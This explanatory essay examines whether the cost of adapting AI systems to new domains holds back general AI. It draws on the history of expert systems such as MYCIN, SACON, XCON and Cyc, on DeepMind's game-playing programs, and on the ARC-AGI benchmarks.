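# Does the cost of moving AI systems to new domains hold back general AI?

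## The question and how to measure the cost of a new domain

For most of the history of artificial intelligence, each system has done one job. A program that finds scratches on phone screens cannot read X-rays. To adapt it, a company must collect new images, pay specialists to label them, retrain the program and check the result. *Adaptation cost* is everything that builders spend to make an existing system work in a new area. The *bottleneck claim* holds that this cost is the main obstacle to replacing useful single-purpose systems with general ones. Builders of expert systems were already complaining in the 1970s about having to write knowledge in by hand, and the same worry has returned in the dispute over what AI companies now spend to train individual skills.

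### Terms

A *domain* is a set of tasks that share knowledge, inputs and standards of success, such as chess, radiology or one company's accounts. A *narrow system* performs well in one domain, but its builders must do further work before it performs well in another. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play draughts. *General AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do, or quickly learn to do, nearly any cognitive task a person can. One example would be a system that kept a firm's accounts and then learned contract law as fast as a good student. Generality comes in degrees. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concedes that people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs do. Even so, people can learn far more kinds of thing than Deep Blue could.

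*Transfer learning* means using what a model learned on one task to learn another with less data or computing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise objects in pictures and then uses that knowledge to recognise activities. Transfer usually comes from *pretraining*, a first stage of training on a large amount of general data. Google's language model BERT, for example, learned by filling in missing words in ordinary text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on data from a particular domain, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A hospital might fine-tune an image model on a few thousand of its labelled scans.

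*Few-shot adaptation*, or in-context learning, does not change the model's weights. The user puts a few examples or instructions into the input, and the model continues the pattern. For instance, if the input contains several English sentences with their French translations and then one more English sentence, the model translates the last one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, while the paper's own model, GPT-3, was typically given between 10 and 100.

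In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a system attempts tasks and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A Go program can improve this way by playing against itself and learning to favour the moves that won. An *RL environment* supplies the tasks and the automatic grader. One example is a mock online shop where a model must process refunds. In *continual learning*, a system keeps what it learns during use and builds on it, so a bookkeeping system corrected in January would still apply the correction in March. *Negative transfer* occurs when training in one domain makes a model worse in another, for example if training on legal contracts makes it worse at everyday conversation.

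### The bottleneck claim and its two readings

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Narrow systems are already useful, so firms build and sell them.
2. Each new domain costs a lot.
3. The economy has very many domains.
4. General AI must therefore wait until the cost of a new domain collapses.

The third step is the easiest to support. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of work. But the first three steps imply only that many jobs are not worth adapting AI to, which is a claim about use. The conclusion about general AI needs a further claim about capability, that a system that needs adapting each time lacks whatever makes intelligence general.

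Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research lab, gave the plainest version of the claim about use at an AI conference held by *Fortune* magazine in November 2021. Hou (2021), in *This A.I. entrepreneur is working to bring machine learning to more industries*, reported that Ng had once built a vision system from 350 million images, while most of the people he asked at a manufacturing conference had around 50 images or fewer. A web search engine or an advertising system can earn over $1 billion, enough to pay for hundreds of engineers. Outside the consumer internet, Ng argued in *How To Unlock AI Value*, the typical case is 10,000 different models worth $1 million to $5 million each. Every factory makes a different product and every hospital codes its records differently, so each needs a system trained on its own data, and nobody can hire 10,000 machine-learning engineers to build them.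 Ng had a commercial interest in this argument, because his company, Landing AI, makes tools that let manufacturers customise systems themselves, but the arithmetic does not depend on that interest.

Li and colleagues turn the same thought into a rule for a single firm. Let *W* be what the firm pays people to do a task, *δ* the share of the work that AI could in principle take over, *r* the fraction of that share it would save at a given level of accuracy, and *κ* the cost of building and running the system. Their model then implies that adopting AI pays only if

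*δ × r × W > κ*

In an invented example, a firm spends $100,000 a year on a task. Looking at things makes up 60% of the work, and a vision system would save 80% of the cost of that part, or $48,000 a year. If the system costs $60,000 a year, the firm should leave the work to people, however good the system is. If ten such firms can share it at $6,000 each, all ten should buy it. Li and colleagues find a similar pattern in their estimates for the US economy. When each firm buys its own system, automation is worth the money for about 11% of the pay that goes to tasks computer vision could affect. The share rises sharply when one system serves every firm with the same task. They studied only vision, and expect the share to be considerably larger once language models are included.

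The capability claim is about the system itself, regardless of the market. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that generative AI carries an "anthropogenic debt": people supply the well-structured problem, the architecture and the training data, and the model does only the simple computation that remains. On this view, a thousand adapted systems would bring general AI no nearer, because people did the intelligent part of each adaptation. The argument has some merit, but dependence on others cannot by itself be the test, because humans, who spend years at school, would fail it too. A better test would be how much outside help each *new* problem takes, which makes adaptation cost a measure of intelligence.

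Either of the two claims can be true without the other. A system might be able to learn any job and still be too expensive for most of them, and cheap specialised systems might fill every factory without any of them being general. People have long treated the two claims as one. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) complained that cost and lead time held back systems engineered for one domain each, which is the claim about use. A little earlier in the same essay, Voss made the ability to acquire skills, as opposed to having them, the mark of general intelligence. Voss also drew a practical conclusion opposite to step 4, that the expense of engineering every domain separately is a reason to pursue general AI directly and solve problems "once, rather than once for each particular domain".

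### What goes into the cost

Adaptation cost has six parts: data, expert labour, engineering, computing, checking and upkeep. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) includes most of them in its account of fine-tuning. A team gathers, processes and labels data from the domain, using experts where the labels need judgement. Engineers then choose and adjust the model and its training objective, and computers update the weights. Finally, the team evaluates the result and refines it if necessary.

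After that, the system needs upkeep. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes this work at national statistical offices, which use machine learning to correct survey data and fill gaps in it. Staff have to watch a deployed model for drift, meaning a decline in performance or some other change in behaviour, and retrain it when needed. If anything in the survey changes, they may have to relabel the old training data. Labelling can take longer than simply making the corrections would have, in which case adapting the model takes more work than it saves.

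The cost of each of these parts depends on how good the system must be. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image-recognition model in 80 settings, varying the number of categories from 2 to 500, the training images per category from 13 to 1,300, and the size of the model from about 7,000 parameters (adjustable weights) to 88 million. More data, more training and larger models all reduced error, but each further increase helped less. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can therefore cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. In their cost model, the cheapest choice is often to stop short of that and have people do the remaining work. A figure for the cost of a new domain means little unless it states how good the system must be.

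### One general base or many separate systems

Suppose a builder wants AI in *N* domains. Building a separate system for each domain costs *s* per system, or *N × s* in total. Building one general base costs *F*, and adapting it costs *c* per domain, for a total of *F + N × c*. If *c* is less than *s*, the general base is cheaper once *N* exceeds *F / (s − c)*.

In an invented example, a separate system for each domain costs $2 million, a shared base costs $500 million and adapting the base to each domain costs $500,000. The two approaches would then cost the same at about 333 domains.

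| Domains | Separate systems | General base plus adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 million | $550 million |
| 1,000 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 10,000 | $20 billion | $5.5 billion |

At 10,000 domains, adaptation accounts for $5 billion of the $5.5 billion total. If each adaptation cost $50,000 instead of $500,000, the total would fall to $1 billion. It would fall by the same amount if the price stayed at $500,000 but each adaptation served ten domains, because the builder would then need only 1,000 of them. The adaptation bill is the number of adaptations times the price of each, so cutting either by the same factor saves the same amount.

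The table also shows that the bottleneck claim has to be about *c*, since only a high *c* holds back general systems. A high *s* makes a $500 million base worth buying.

*Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the computing time for different ways of making small language models for nine kinds of text, including legal documents, parliamentary proceedings and medical abstracts. Pretraining a separate model for one domain took up to 130 hours on a graphics processor. Training a shared base model took up to 650 hours, after which each domain took no more than another half hour. Using the upper figures, the two methods take about the same time for five domains, but for nine the separate models take 1,170 hours and the shared base takes roughly 655. The separate models were better at predicting text in their own domains, so the two methods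 did not produce quite equivalent models. These figures exclude the time people spent collecting or checking the text.

Running costs also complicate the comparison. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for models that are merely sufficient for their domain, on the grounds that general ones use more energy and memory and respond more slowly. In experiments by Grangier and colleagues, a model with about six times as many parameters as a smaller one took about four times as much computing to run. If a general system costs one cent more per use than a specialist, a task done a hundred million times a year costs an extra $1 million a year, which can exceed what the builder saved on adaptation.

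The formula also treats *F* and *c* as independent, but they are not. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a general producer brings a technology up to some level of performance, and specialists decide whether to pay to raise it further for their own domains. A better base may leave them less to do. Specialists can be contributors, who invest in adaptation, free-riders, who sell the base as it stands, or abstainers, who leave their domain without the technology. For a free-rider, *c* is zero. In these terms, the claim about use is that the economy has many abstainers.

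*N* is the hardest quantity to determine. O\*NET yields about a thousand domains if each occupation is a domain and nearly nineteen thousand if each task is. Ng's account implies that even the larger number is too low, because inspecting parts for defects is a different problem in every plant. Li and colleagues get their large economy-wide savings by letting one system serve all firms that perform the same task, which Ng said could not happen in manufacturing. But Ng was writing in 2021 about models that had to be trained on each plant's own pictures. Whether two factories count as one domain or two depends on what the system has already learned, so a better base can lower *N* as well as *c*.

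### Two routes to general AI

In 2020, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguished two routes to general AI, a distinction that matters for step 4 of the argument. On the *task-based* route, developers optimise systems for one task after another until the systems cover nearly everything people do. Ngo compared this to electricity, a general technology that still needs a separately designed appliance for each use. On the *generalisation-based* route, a system uses what it learned elsewhere to do new tasks with little or no training on them. His example was GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict the next word and then did well on other language tasks without fine-tuning.

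Ngo expected the task-based route to work well wherever data is plentiful. He thought it would produce superhuman driverless cars first, and might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics if someone could gather the right training data. He doubted it would work for jobs like running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the firm's culture, its rivals, the government and how all of these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate that the way they can simulate a board game, and there are far too few chief executives to learn from, since reinforcement learning often needs billions of training steps for much simpler tasks. People can do the job because they use skills they learned doing other things. Ngo expected AI to become able to do it in the same way, well before anyone could train AI for the job directly.

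This argument is more about data than money. For a job like that, it may be impossible to put a number on *s*, because the training set may not be available at any price. So on Ngo's account the obstacle in step 2 is real, but it blocks only the task-based route, and general AI arrives by the other one. Eric Drexler took the opposite view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2019), and expected task-by-task development to scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. Ngo treated the two routes as ends of a spectrum, partly because the line between one task and the next is somewhat arbitrary. In a later interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), he made the testable prediction that successive systems would need less and less data to become competent in new domains.

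### How the claim could fail

If Ngo's prediction holds, *c* becomes small. A page of instructions would replace ten thousand labelled examples, and a large *N* would matter much less. Data is only one of the six parts, though. A hospital that no longer needs to label scans to train the system would still need scans and radiologists to check how often it misses a tumour.

The claim would also fail if AI did the work that makes up *c*, such as collecting the data, writing the code and running the tests, which people do now. Drexler's picture relies on this, since AI that automates AI research and development is central to it. *c* would then consist largely of computing, and it could stay high in machine time even if the shortage of engineers that worried Ng disappeared.

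Finally, a single round of training might prepare a system for most domains. Training on some tasks would then improve performance on many others, and the system would need far fewer separate adaptations than there are domains. Negative transfer, in which training on some tasks lowers performance on others, has the opposite effect. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to test a system in domains that its training left out, because enough data and practice can produce a high score in almost any domain that the training included.

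## Expert systems: moving MYCIN from infections to aircraft wings

An *expert system* is a program that solves problems in one specialty by applying rules its builders obtained from a specialist. Researchers at Stanford University built several in the 1970s and recorded how long the rules took to write. They also tried reusing the same reasoning program in other domains, so their records are an early measurement of *c*, the cost of adapting a shared base to a new domain.

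### How MYCIN worked

MYCIN diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs to treat them. A doctor typed in test results and answered the program's questions. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, printed one of its rules, which amounts to this:

*If* the culture came from the patient's blood, the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative on a standard staining test, and the patient has weakened defences against infection, *then* there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

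The 0.6 records how confident the expert was in the rule. MYCIN applied its rules by *backward chaining*, working back from the conclusion it needed to the facts. To find which family of bacteria an organism belongs to, for example, the program looks for rules that end in a conclusion about the family. One of them requires a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen, in a patient who did not catch the infection in hospital. If the program has the stain and the shape but not the organism's need for oxygen, finding that need becomes a new goal, and another rule may settle it with a confidence of, say, 0.8. The program prompts the doctor for where the patient caught the infection. A doctor who wants to know the reason for a question can have the program print the rule it is applying.

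In an early evaluation outside the clinic, most of a panel of experts rated MYCIN's decisions as good as or identical to their own in 90% of cases. MYCIN's procedure for applying rules isn't specific to medicine, though, and would work the same way on rules about any other subject.

### Taking out the medicine

MYCIN's builders had kept the medical rules separate from the program that applied them, partly to test whether they could substitute rules from another domain. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* recounts how Bill van Melle tried this in 1974 with the service manual of a 1975 Pontiac. He had to understand a system before he could write rules for diagnosing it, so he chose the simple horn circuit and covered it in 15 rules. The trial supported the builders' hope that the program could be reused, but it also exposed medical assumptions in the code, which sometimes used the word "organism"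 to mean "cause". Van Melle's work led to EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN", which consisted of the reasoning program, its explanation facility and tools for entering new rules.

SACON, which gave advice on structural engineering, was a harder test. Engineers used a simulation program called MARC to study problems such as metal fatigue in aircraft wings, but MARC offered so many methods that learning to use them all well took about a year. Engineers answered SACON's questions about a structure, and it recommended a way to analyse it. In a 1978 demonstration, an engineer described the wing of a Boeing 747, including its material, length, weight and load, and SACON recommended a type of analysis and specific checks for fatigue and accumulated strain. Its rules had the same form as MYCIN's. For example, fatigue was a concern if the part was metal and the stress, the number of load cycles and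 the tolerable error all fell within certain ranges.

Bennett and Engelmore report in *Experience Using EMYCIN* that the facilities for consultation, explanation and answering questions needed no significant reprogramming. Their medical origins showed in only a few places, mainly the wording of prompts and advice. But none of SACON's 170 rules came from MYCIN. The expert spent about two person-months explaining the task and formulating the knowledge, and implementing and testing the rules took about two more. That works out at roughly four hours a rule, though by the end a new rule took only about two. The estimate leaves out meetings, demonstrations, report writing and the work of defining the problem, so the total effort was greater. SACON covered only part of structural analysis, and left out problems involving heat or behaviour that changes over time.

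CLOT, a program for diagnosing bleeding disorders, took much less work to build. Its builders spent one day on the main concepts and two more on the details, about 60 person-hours for 60 rules, or one hour per rule. Bennett and Engelmore credit much of this to better tools. For instance, EMYCIN now accepted rules in a shorthand and checked whether a new rule duplicated an old one. But CLOT's knowledge came from a third-year medical student, and no expert physician had refined it. Bennett and Engelmore guessed that an expert could now fill in the rest more quickly, but they had not had a chance to test this. CLOT was also a medical program built on a base designed for medicine. The drop from four hours per rule to one therefore reflects an easier move and a lower standard as well as a real saving, and the published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

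PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, better shows how much work it took to build a system that people used. Feigenbaum reported that its first 55 rules took less than 50 hours with the expert and less than 20 person-weeks of engineers' work. The team drew the rules from 100 patients' cases and tested them on 150 others. The program agreed with the expert about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the team counted a match.

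The EMYCIN version was a prototype. It ran on a large research computer at Stanford, which was no use to a hospital laboratory, so the team rewrote the rules as ordinary procedures in BASIC. *PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) reports 64 rules in the EMYCIN version and 400 in the working hospital version. The two versions became incompatible, and a change to one was sometimes hard to make in the other. The hospital version had interpreted more than 4,000 cases, and the specialists accepted about 85% of its reports unchanged. But it no longer contained the shared reasoning program. EMYCIN had reduced the work of finding out what the rules should be, but the hospital still needed software of its own.

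### Upkeep at Digital Equipment

None of these figures includes years of upkeep. The best record of upkeep comes from XCON, which checked orders at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers chose from many components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. XCON corrected the orders and worked out where each part should go in the cabinet.

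Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University delivered the first version of XCON, with about 750 rules, in 1980. Polit, writing from inside DEC in *R1 And Beyond*, reports that most of the engineers who took it over knew little about AI and needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it. When DEC added a related system to help salespeople put orders together, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

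*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. As a rough illustration, if each of those 3,100 changes took two hours, SACON's rate for a new rule, upkeep would take 6,200 hours a year, or three to four people working full time. Building all of SACON took around 680 hours at four hours a rule, so XCON would have needed about nine times that much work each year to stay correct. DEC's actual hours may have been quite different, because SACON's rate comes from a small set of rules, and Soloway and colleagues say that XCON was becoming harder and harder to change, which is why DEC designed a new rule language and began rewriting the system in it.

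DEC kept paying for XCON because it had become part of how the company manufactured computers. The rules changed because the products changed, regardless of the number of orders. A company with as many products but a tenth of the sales would have paid about as much to update the rules and might not have found XCON worth paying for, as the claim about use predicts.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

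Bruce Buchanan and colleagues at Stanford had noticed in 1970 that putting knowledge into a program was the slow part. They were working on DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. *Knowledge Engineering* gives an example from DENDRAL's earliest version, which had the atomic weight of carbon written into its code, so adding an element or isotope meant editing the code. Moving such facts into separate tables, and later into rules, made them easy to change, but acquiring them was still difficult. Feigenbaum called the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems, and it became known as the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*.

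Feigenbaum thought the difficulty lay in the nature of expertise. Much of what experts know consists of good guesses and good practice that no textbook records, and they cannot simply recite it. A "knowledge engineer" therefore had to draw it out by working through many particular problems with them. During the work on SACON, the engineer played the part of EMYCIN, asking the expert for whatever rule the program would have needed next. The work of the specialists whom AI companies now pay to produce training material clearly descends from this job.

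Once the main concepts were in place, work on MYCIN followed a cycle. The expert proposed a rule, the engineer entered it and reran old cases to check that nothing had broken, and the expert then tried new cases until something went wrong. The builders had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others or learning how the program would use it. Both assumptions were partly wrong. Some experts needed to see similar rules before they could decide how confident to be in a new one, and PUFF's builders found that changing one rule sometimes altered the effect of others. *Knowledge Engineering* concedes that the group had underestimated the intellectual effort involved.

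META-DENDRAL, a Stanford program, did part of this work itself. It searched for rules that would explain measurements from molecules whose structure chemists already knew. Feigenbaum reported that its rules rivalled those of the chemists on the project, and that it found good rules for a family of molecules whose theory chemists had not fully worked out. So even in the 1970s, a program could ease the bottleneck. But people had already chosen the form of the rules and collected the data, and few specialties have data that clean.

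Feigenbaum also argued that a system's power to solve problems comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only slightly from its general method of reasoning. He thought the same was largely true of people, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, likewise observed that these programs often succeeded because of their narrow focus. If this is a complete account of intelligence, general AI would have to be an enormous collection of specialties, each paid for separately, and the cost of moving systems to new domains would hold it back.

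EMYCIN supports the first half of Feigenbaum's argument. Its reasoning program needed almost no changes for engineering, but it was useless there until someone supplied 170 rules. The comparison with people is weaker. A chess master who doesn't know algebra can learn it from a textbook and a teacher, without anyone having to encode each rule. EMYCIN got no better at learning from one domain to the next, but its builders did, and they put what they learned into better tools, which helps explain why CLOT was quicker to build than SACON. Roitblat's complaint that people do the intelligent part of each adaptation fits these systems.

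### Cyc: paying for common sense once

According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), Doug Lenat, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford, liked to tell the story of a medical program that diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper about Lenat's later work, attributes this kind of failure to missing general knowledge. A program may have many rules about skin disease but no rule that inanimate objects do not get diseases.

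In 1984 Lenat began a project called Cyc to write that general knowledge down. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, expected it to let programs use common sense when they ran out of specialist rules, and to make new specialist knowledge easier to add. They wanted Cyc to hold what a short encyclopedia contains and, more importantly, what its writers assume readers already know. Their first article was about coke, the fuel made from coal. It did not mention that half a piece of coke is still coke, or that nobody would go to the trouble of making coke from coal unless coke were worth more. The team had to enter facts like these by hand.

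Adding knowledge to Cyc was supposed to get easier as the system grew, because it would be more likely to contain something similar enough to copy. Someone who has already described lions, for example, can describe tigers by copying the entry and changing a few details. Lenat and colleagues hoped Cyc would eventually find the similarities and make some of the changes itself. If it had a record of how fighting a disease resembles fighting a war, it could take a rule about infiltrating an enemy army and suggest a medical counterpart. In 1985 each new article needed dozens of new pieces of common sense, but Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one piece for every ten articles. They estimated that entering a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles would take about 150 person-years. In terms of the earlier formula, they proposed to put a lot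 of work into *F*, the shared base, to reduce *c*.

Ten years later, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken a person-century of work and that the team had entered about a million statements by hand. Two examples were that you have to be awake to eat and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. The second is false during heart surgery, and the team found that almost everything in Cyc was true only in certain contexts, which they then had to specify. They also gave up MYCIN's method of attaching a number to each rule, because it became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Lenat still thought the laborious part was nearly over. He expected the hand-written knowledge to form a "critical mass" that Cyc could then add to by reading and by machine learning.

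That never happened on the scale he hoped for. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which puts the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. On those figures, each statement cost less than $7 and took about seven minutes of someone's time, assuming 1,800 working hours a year, compared with four hours for a rule in SACON. A SACON rule could have four conditions, while many of Cyc's statements were a single short fact. Still, the comparison suggests that the money and time spent on each entry were not why Cyc failed. Common sense needed a very large number of entries, and nobody could say how many would be enough.

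The shared base also did not remove the work of moving to a new domain. When Cycorp, the company that took over the project, began selling Cyc more widely, its staff still interviewed specialists and read company documents or medical histories for each use, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Once they had done this, Cyc's common-sense knowledge did help. In a search for insider dealing, Cyc found on an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. It flagged a possible case because it held the general rule that people who sit together know each other. Nobody has published figures showing whether Cyc made this work cheaper than starting from an empty program like EMYCIN.

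Liu concludes in *Cyc* that there is still no evidence that the system has general intelligence, and blames Cycorp's secrecy for making matters worse. Secrecy could partly explain the lack of evidence, since outsiders had little opportunity to test Cyc. But a company with a generally intelligent system to sell would have had every reason to demonstrate it. The lack of evidence therefore counts against the idea that people can write down enough knowledge by hand to make a system general. It is much weaker evidence about shared knowledge bases that acquire their knowledge in some other way.

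Lenat eventually argued, in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine language models, which produce plausible text, with a system like Cyc that can show each step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. By then most AI researchers had long since turned to programs that learn from data.

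## Games: from AlphaGo to puzzles a system has never seen

Board games suit programs that learn from data because the rules are exact, a computer can tell who won, and a program can play against itself as many times as the computing budget allows. Between 2016 and 2019 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, used these advantages to build a series of game-playing programs, each needing less human input than the one before.

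### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, first learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. Its engineers also gave it Go-specific descriptions of each position, such as how many stones a move would capture. A year later, AlphaGo Zero did without the human games and most of these descriptions. It still relied on the symmetry of Go, in which rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing, so every position yields eight for training. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction.

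*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, DeepMind's 2017 paper, reports that AlphaZero started from random play, knew only the rules, and within 24 hours was playing chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are worth considering. A search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead along the most promising lines, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its estimates better match the moves the search chose and the game's result. The improved network then guides the next search.

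Nothing in this loop is specific to chess. Engineers had to program the rules and decide how to represent the board and the moves, but they did not have to consult a grandmaster. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that earlier chess and shogi programs had all relied on heuristics written for the particular game.

MuZero, the last of the series, also did without the rules of the game when planning. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), MuZero converts its observations into an internal state, learns to predict how each action would change that state, and uses those predictions to plan. It still received the legal moves in the current position and the score from the game. It played the three board games at a superhuman level and set new records on Atari video games, where it had no simulator to search.

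| Program | What people supplied for each game | What it played |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, human games, hand-made descriptions of positions | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules, the board's symmetries | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | A game to play, with its legal moves and score | Go, chess, shogi, Atari games |

The trained networks did not transfer between games. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. DeepMind therefore had to start training for each game from random play. Chess took about 44 million games over nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. DeepMind finished in nine hours by using 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate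 the games and another 64 to train the network, for a total of about 45,000 chip-hours.

At an assumed price of one dollar per chip-hour, training AlphaZero to play chess cost $45,000. Four person-months of work, roughly the time it took to write SACON's rules, would cost the same at a salary of $135,000 a year. The two products aren't equal, since AlphaZero became far better at its job than SACON ever was, but the comparison shows that the cost of adaptation had shifted from expert labour to computing without disappearing. Computing could replace that labour only because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and cheaply. Nobody can run 44 million trial versions of a company, which was Ngo's point about chief executives.

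### One network for many games

The next step was to train a single network on many games at once. DeepMind's Gato (2022) had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted text, pictures, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence and trained the network to predict what came next. Using the same weights for every task, Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks.

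Gato learned to control things by imitating recorded demonstrations, and the expert was usually another program that researchers had already trained on that one task by reinforcement learning. In terms of the earlier formula, researchers had to put in *N × s*, what it took to build all the separate systems, before they could train the general one. Gato made the result more compact, but it still needed the specialists.

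DeepMind also kept four tasks out of the training data and then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on them. Pretraining generally helped the model learn from fewer demonstrations. It did not help on the Atari game Boxing, where a network trained from scratch did at least as well. Boxing looks unlike most of Gato's training data, so this is weak evidence of negative transfer, where earlier training hurts performance on a new task, and better evidence that transfer depends on how closely the new task resembles the training data. DeepMind would have preferred to include a demonstration of the new task in Gato's input, as users do with language models, but the demonstrations were too long to fit.

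DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, presented in 2023, learned new tasks without any change to its weights. It acted in a simulated world of rooms and objects, where a task might require combining two objects into a third under rules the agent had to discover. A generator could produce more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks. The training system chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability, and it rewarded the agent for improving over several attempts at the same task, so the agent learned to experiment. It then worked out unfamiliar tasks, including some that people had designed by hand, within minutes, about as quickly as human players.

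All of those tasks took place in the same simulator, with the same controls and physics. Adding a task there cost almost nothing because DeepMind had already paid to build the simulator and the task generator and to train the agent. The agent could do nothing outside that simulator. It is hard to say whether the Adaptive Agent mastered a vast number of domains or just one, and the same doubt applies to the tests researchers now use to measure general intelligence.

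### Measuring how quickly a system learns

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed such a measure in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. What matters is how efficiently a system acquires skills it was not prepared for. Stripped of its details, his formula is an average over many tasks of

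*generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)*

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from anything the system has already encountered. Prior knowledge is what the builders put into the system, and experience is what it has practised on. A person who learns a card game in one evening scores well by this standard. AlphaZero scores poorly at chess, despite its playing strength, because the measure divides by experience and AlphaZero had 44 million games of it.

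The measure is roughly the inverse of adaptation cost, but while it includes data and built-in expertise, it leaves out the cost of checking a system or keeping it up to date.

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the rule turns every shape upside down. The only knowledge solvers need is what small children have, such as that objects persist and can be inside one another. Each puzzle takes people about 30 seconds on average, compared with about five minutes for one in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025.

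Both sets were hard to memorise because every puzzle had its own rule and the official test puzzles were secret, but a system could still practise on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation, which runs the tests, believes that leading models had such practice, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

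The yearly competition for small systems followed a similar course. In 2020 the winner got about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 by searching combinations of hand-written operations. In 2025 the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% after training on synthetic puzzles, at about $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

### ARC-AGI-3

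The foundation responded in March 2026 with a set of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on cells. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the goal, and has to experiment to work out the rules and what counts as winning, then win over several levels that build on one another.

The designers tried to make every game a new problem. To check, they asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. The same test could in principle help to count domains elsewhere, for example to decide whether inspecting phone screens and inspecting car doors are one job or two.

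Scores depend on how many actions a player takes, compared with a good human player on first sight of the same level:

*level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²*

If the person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The rule limits the extra credit for using fewer actions than the person and gives later levels more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so time spent thinking doesn't affect the score.

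Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished. Each game can therefore be solved by some people, but the typical person does not get full marks. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

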